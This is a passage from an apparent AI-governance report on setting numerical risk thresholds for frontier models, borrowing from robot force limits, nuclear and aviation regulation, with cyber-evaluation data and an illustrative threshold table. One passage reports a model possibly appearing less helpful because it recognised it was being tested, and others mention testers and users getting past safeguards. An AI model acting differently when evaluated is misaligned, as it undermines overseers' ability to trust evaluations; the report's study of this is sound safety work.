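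Incident records are more useful for estimating the individual steps of a risk model. A company can record how often its classifiers were off, how often users got past them, and how long each failure lasted before anyone noticed. These events are common enough to measure, unlike AI-enabled epidemics, whose yearly rate a company can't observe. A modeller could use the data in place of some of the experts' guesses.

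## What AI thresholds can borrow, and where the comparison fails

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical risk limits decades before anyone needed them for AI, and several researchers want AI developers to borrow from those limits. The history of robot force limits is less well known, but the methods used to set them may be easier to copy than another industry's numbers.

### Borrowing from other safety fields

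According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. This may be why so many accept a yearly risk of one in a million that a given person will die. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so an AI regulator has no settled figure to copy.

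Maritime regulators calculated aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

The main objection to borrowing is that the methods behind other fields' numbers don't transfer to AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail and estimate a probability for each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose system used in open-ended settings. AI also has no long accident record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk uses of AI, similar to the expert process that produced aviation's limit of one in a billion.

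*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has many more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect and develops faster. Hatz replies that these differences can be instructive, since they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study other fields, but it doesn't justify copying their limits.

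*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains that nuclear regulators also require an analysis that doesn't use probabilities. It covers a limited set of scenarios and ensures a basic level of resilience through different layers of protection. This approach may transfer to AI better than the probabilities do. For example, an AI regulator could require several independent safeguards against model theft without first estimating how likely a theft is.

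AI companies don't always explain why they depart from other industries' norms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes such explanations in its grading criteria, and gave one company's framework 0% on that criterion.

### Name the harm before choosing the test

The German insurers defined the worst injury a collision could cause before they listed any forces. An AI developer following this approach would state the harm, in deaths or dollars, before choosing a benchmark. OpenAI defines severe harm this way, and California law defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but that wording doesn't specify how much harm is severe.

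*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between acceptance criteria and harm as unsolved. When a threshold is defined only by a capability, it is hard to say which safeguards are sufficient, because nobody has specified what they must prevent.

The endpoint should also be defined as either the harm from a single event or a yearly total. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. About 73% of that would come from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and simple ransomware, and hardly any of these would cause $1 billion in damage on its own. A limit on yearly damage and a limit on single disasters could therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same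 model.

Nobody can yet model how AI that speeds up AI research could lead to harm. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. That is as much extra progress as a year at double speed. The threshold is a reasonable stopgap, but nobody can say how much harm it would prevent.

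### Publish the spread of results and the chosen point

The Mainz team published its percentiles, so anyone can see that pressure at ISO's limits would hurt most of the volunteers. AI developers could likewise publish the results of every run, participant or expert, and state which point in that range triggers safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report much of this, including the number of runs, the uncertainty, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Outsiders can also use it to grade companies' reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three from the spring of 2025.

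The choice of point matters as much for AI as it did for robots. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could check whether the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. Using the upper end is more cautious, since it makes a model less likely to pass merely because the test was small and noisy.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate is above zero in The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated network. They want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the statistical method they name, a single success is enough to lift the lower bound above zero. For one success in ten runs, the bound is 0.25%. If they required a lower bound above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten.

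### Mark the guesses

ISO warned that its contact limits would probably change, and DGUV noted which ones came from pain measurements and which from older literature. In AI, Anterola and colleagues likewise separate numbers based on outside evidence from their own assumptions. Their starting figure of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from a study that combined surveys of victims with spending on security. They themselves divided that total among ten kinds of attack, adjusting the amounts until they added up to the total.

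They also disclose an inconsistency in their estimates for attacks on large companies. They take a 60% chance of success from Mythos Preview's results on the simulated network, but multiplying their estimates for the individual steps gives only 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question, and reporting both figures is more useful to a critic than reporting only one.

AI companies tend to call their verdicts on models provisional, but not the thresholds themselves. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, though the company said it did "not have definitive evidence". Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it wrote that it would probably reword its biological thresholds because they did not match the risks it had in mind well.

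### Pay someone else to repeat the experiment

The dispute over ISO's pressure limits became known because an insurer paid a second institute to test volunteers and DGUV's institute lent the testers the original instrument. The closest equivalent in AI is in cybersecurity, where the AI Security Institute runs models from different companies on the same simulated network. However, Anterola and colleagues note that nobody else has independently replicated its results.

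Work on biological risks is further behind. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the path to a weapon than any benchmark, but outsiders can't repeat them. Researchers have also published expert estimates and trials with control groups, but no single exercise combines separate estimates for every stage of an attack, comparison with a clear baseline and support from several companies. A European consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem.

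When details are too dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Paying two teams to assess the same model separately could test whether a threshold is that specific.

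### Assess the application

ISO now applies the word "collaborative" to an application because a weak robot holding a knife is still dangerous. Jackson and colleagues similarly want to assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces. Who can use the system matters too. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly cyber damage from a model like Mythos Preview under different kinds of access:

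| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $136 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | $68 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted customers is wide because unskilled criminals would rarely pass an identity check, but a hostile state could pose as a legitimate business. All the exposure figures are assumptions, useful mainly for showing what an auditor should measure. For example, to keep the added damage below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

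By the same calculation, a model could stay below the proposed threshold and still cause most of the harm. The estimated added damage is about $50 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated network, because phishing and simple malware don't require the ability to complete it.

Companies already adjust access in practice. After OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, it added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users.

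### Decide in advance how the limit will change

ISO has fixed review periods and a committee that can change its limits, but the disputed pressures have remained in place since 2016. An AI threshold should therefore have both a review date and a list of events that would force a decision, such as a failed replication or a test that has become too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for something similar, the conditions that would falsify a developer's conclusions.

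*Bounding the Black Box* proposes that standards bodies, including ISO, turn publicly agreed failure rates into enforceable rules. When the paper appeared in April 2026, no major jurisdiction had begun to set such rates. ISO would also have to work much faster than it did on the robot specification, which took six years to draft. An AI specification that took that long would be obsolete before publication.

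### Nobody can safely test for a catastrophe

Researchers could measure pain thresholds because slight pain is common and stops soon after the pressure does. AI developers can't cause a small catastrophe to find out where a large one begins, so they would need to measure a milder effect that reliably comes before a catastrophe, as pain comes before injury when a robot keeps pressing.

Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Minor computer break-ins by criminals who use AI are common enough to count, so they could serve as an early endpoint for cyberattacks. Researchers would first have to show that minor break-ins increase before major attacks do, and by roughly how much. That pattern may not hold, because tricking someone out of a password takes different skills from shutting down a power grid.

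For biology, the milder effect could be success at harmless laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues explain that AI already helps a great deal with gathering information, but an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. So more help with the easy stages may hardly change the overall risk, and an early endpoint should come from the hard, practical stages. Researchers can't check whether success at harmless tasks predicts success with a weapon, but they could check whether it predicts success at other difficult, harmless projects.

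### Attackers look for the weak point

A robot doesn't aim for the larynx, whereas many AI thresholds exist because people may deliberately misuse a model.

An attacker who can choose between several routes has the same advantage as one who can try several times. With three independent routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Blocking one route only reduces that chance to 36%. Anterola and colleagues make this calculation for stages of a biological attack that an attacker could complete in more than one way, and warn that treating such a stage as a single obstacle understates the risk.

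The rate at which paid testers get past a model's safeguards could serve as an early endpoint. A developer would have to show that its testers usually find a weakness before criminals do, by comparing the dates of the testers' discoveries with records of real misuse.

Unlike skin, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 may have looked less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's trials because it recognised that it was being tested. The difference could also be due to chance.

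### Models and defences keep changing

AI models change much faster than the human tissue that the robot limits are based on. In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged 22, although part of the gain came from a computing budget ten times as large. Defences also change. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help, but if it prevented three quarters of the added damage from the most common crimes, their overall total would fall from $68 billion to $31 billion.

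Comparisons with a world without AI are also becoming harder. Jackson and colleagues expect that it will soon be difficult to find attacks that don't involve AI, so researchers may have to recruit volunteers to estimate what people can do without it.

Partial progress could serve as an early endpoint. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps without ever finishing the attack, which other models did two months later. To rely on this measure, evaluators would have to show that the number of steps completed predicts when a model will start to succeed. So far it is only a rough guide, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same average number of steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

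### The people at risk may be far away

A force limit protects people within the robot's reach, who usually work for the company that installed it. They can learn about the limit and complain about it. But a hospital patient whose operation is cancelled because of a cyberattack may never have used the AI model involved in the attack.

US nuclear regulators also protect people who are not customers, but they can define whom to protect by distance from a plant. They set one limit for the risk to individuals within a mile and another for the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to cover the whole world. Such a limit could still give extra protection to vulnerable groups, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

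Reports of minor harm from outsiders, such as short outages at hospitals, could give early warning. They would be useful only if investigators recorded whether AI had contributed, and Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws don't record this. Researchers would then have to show that an increase in reports reflected a real change in attacks, because better reporting would also increase the count.

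### An illustrative threshold for cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the better field for a worked example because the companies' current rules can lead to different outcomes for similar models. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's High threshold. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger.

The entry below is an illustrative rewrite of the part of OpenAI's High threshold that concerns automated attacks. Its limits are invented, and no company or standards body uses it.

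| Item | Provisional entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm endpoint | One attack that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Chosen, following California law |
| Measured proxy | Taking over a simulated company network while a security team tries to stop the attack | Chosen; no data yet link it to the endpoint |
| Evidence | GPT-6.2 Astra took over an undefended network in 12 of 12 runs | Measured, but under easier conditions |
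| Chosen level | A success rate of 2% per attempt | Chosen, so that five attempts succeed less than 10% of the time |
| Margin | A factor of two, so the test must rule out a rate above 1% | Estimated from the effect of larger computing budgets |
| Test | 299 runs with safeguards off and a fixed budget | Calculated |
| Consequence | After any success, only vetted customers may use the model until an outside audit approves wider access | Chosen |
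| Review | June 1, 2027, or earlier if a second laboratory gets a different result or a real attack causes $100 million in damage | Chosen |

The margin determines the number of runs. If a model's true success rate were 1%, it would have just under a 5% chance of failing all 299 runs. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the institute's hardest network cost $168, so all of them would cost about $50,000. Building a realistic network and paying its defenders would cost far more.

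The evidence for the margin is weak. On The Last Ones, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved results by up to 59%. A factor of two would cover one such increase, but two in a row could multiply the results by about 2.5. Toxicologists have a more established convention. They often divide the highest dose that did no harm to animals by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. AI evaluators would need years of comparisons between tests and real attacks to support a similar rule.

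The strict test would also delay some models that meet the limit. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, would still succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests, and then could not be publicly released for a while. A regulator might accept these delays, but should say so when it sets the limit.

The biggest weakness is the missing link between the proxy and the endpoint. Researchers could correct the entry over time by comparing test results with police reports, insurance claims and records of real break-ins, but they couldn't do the same for a biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can check estimates of how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. Their paper describes what such a threshold might look like but doesn't set one, because the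 expert estimates it needs for the practical stages of an attack don't exist yet.
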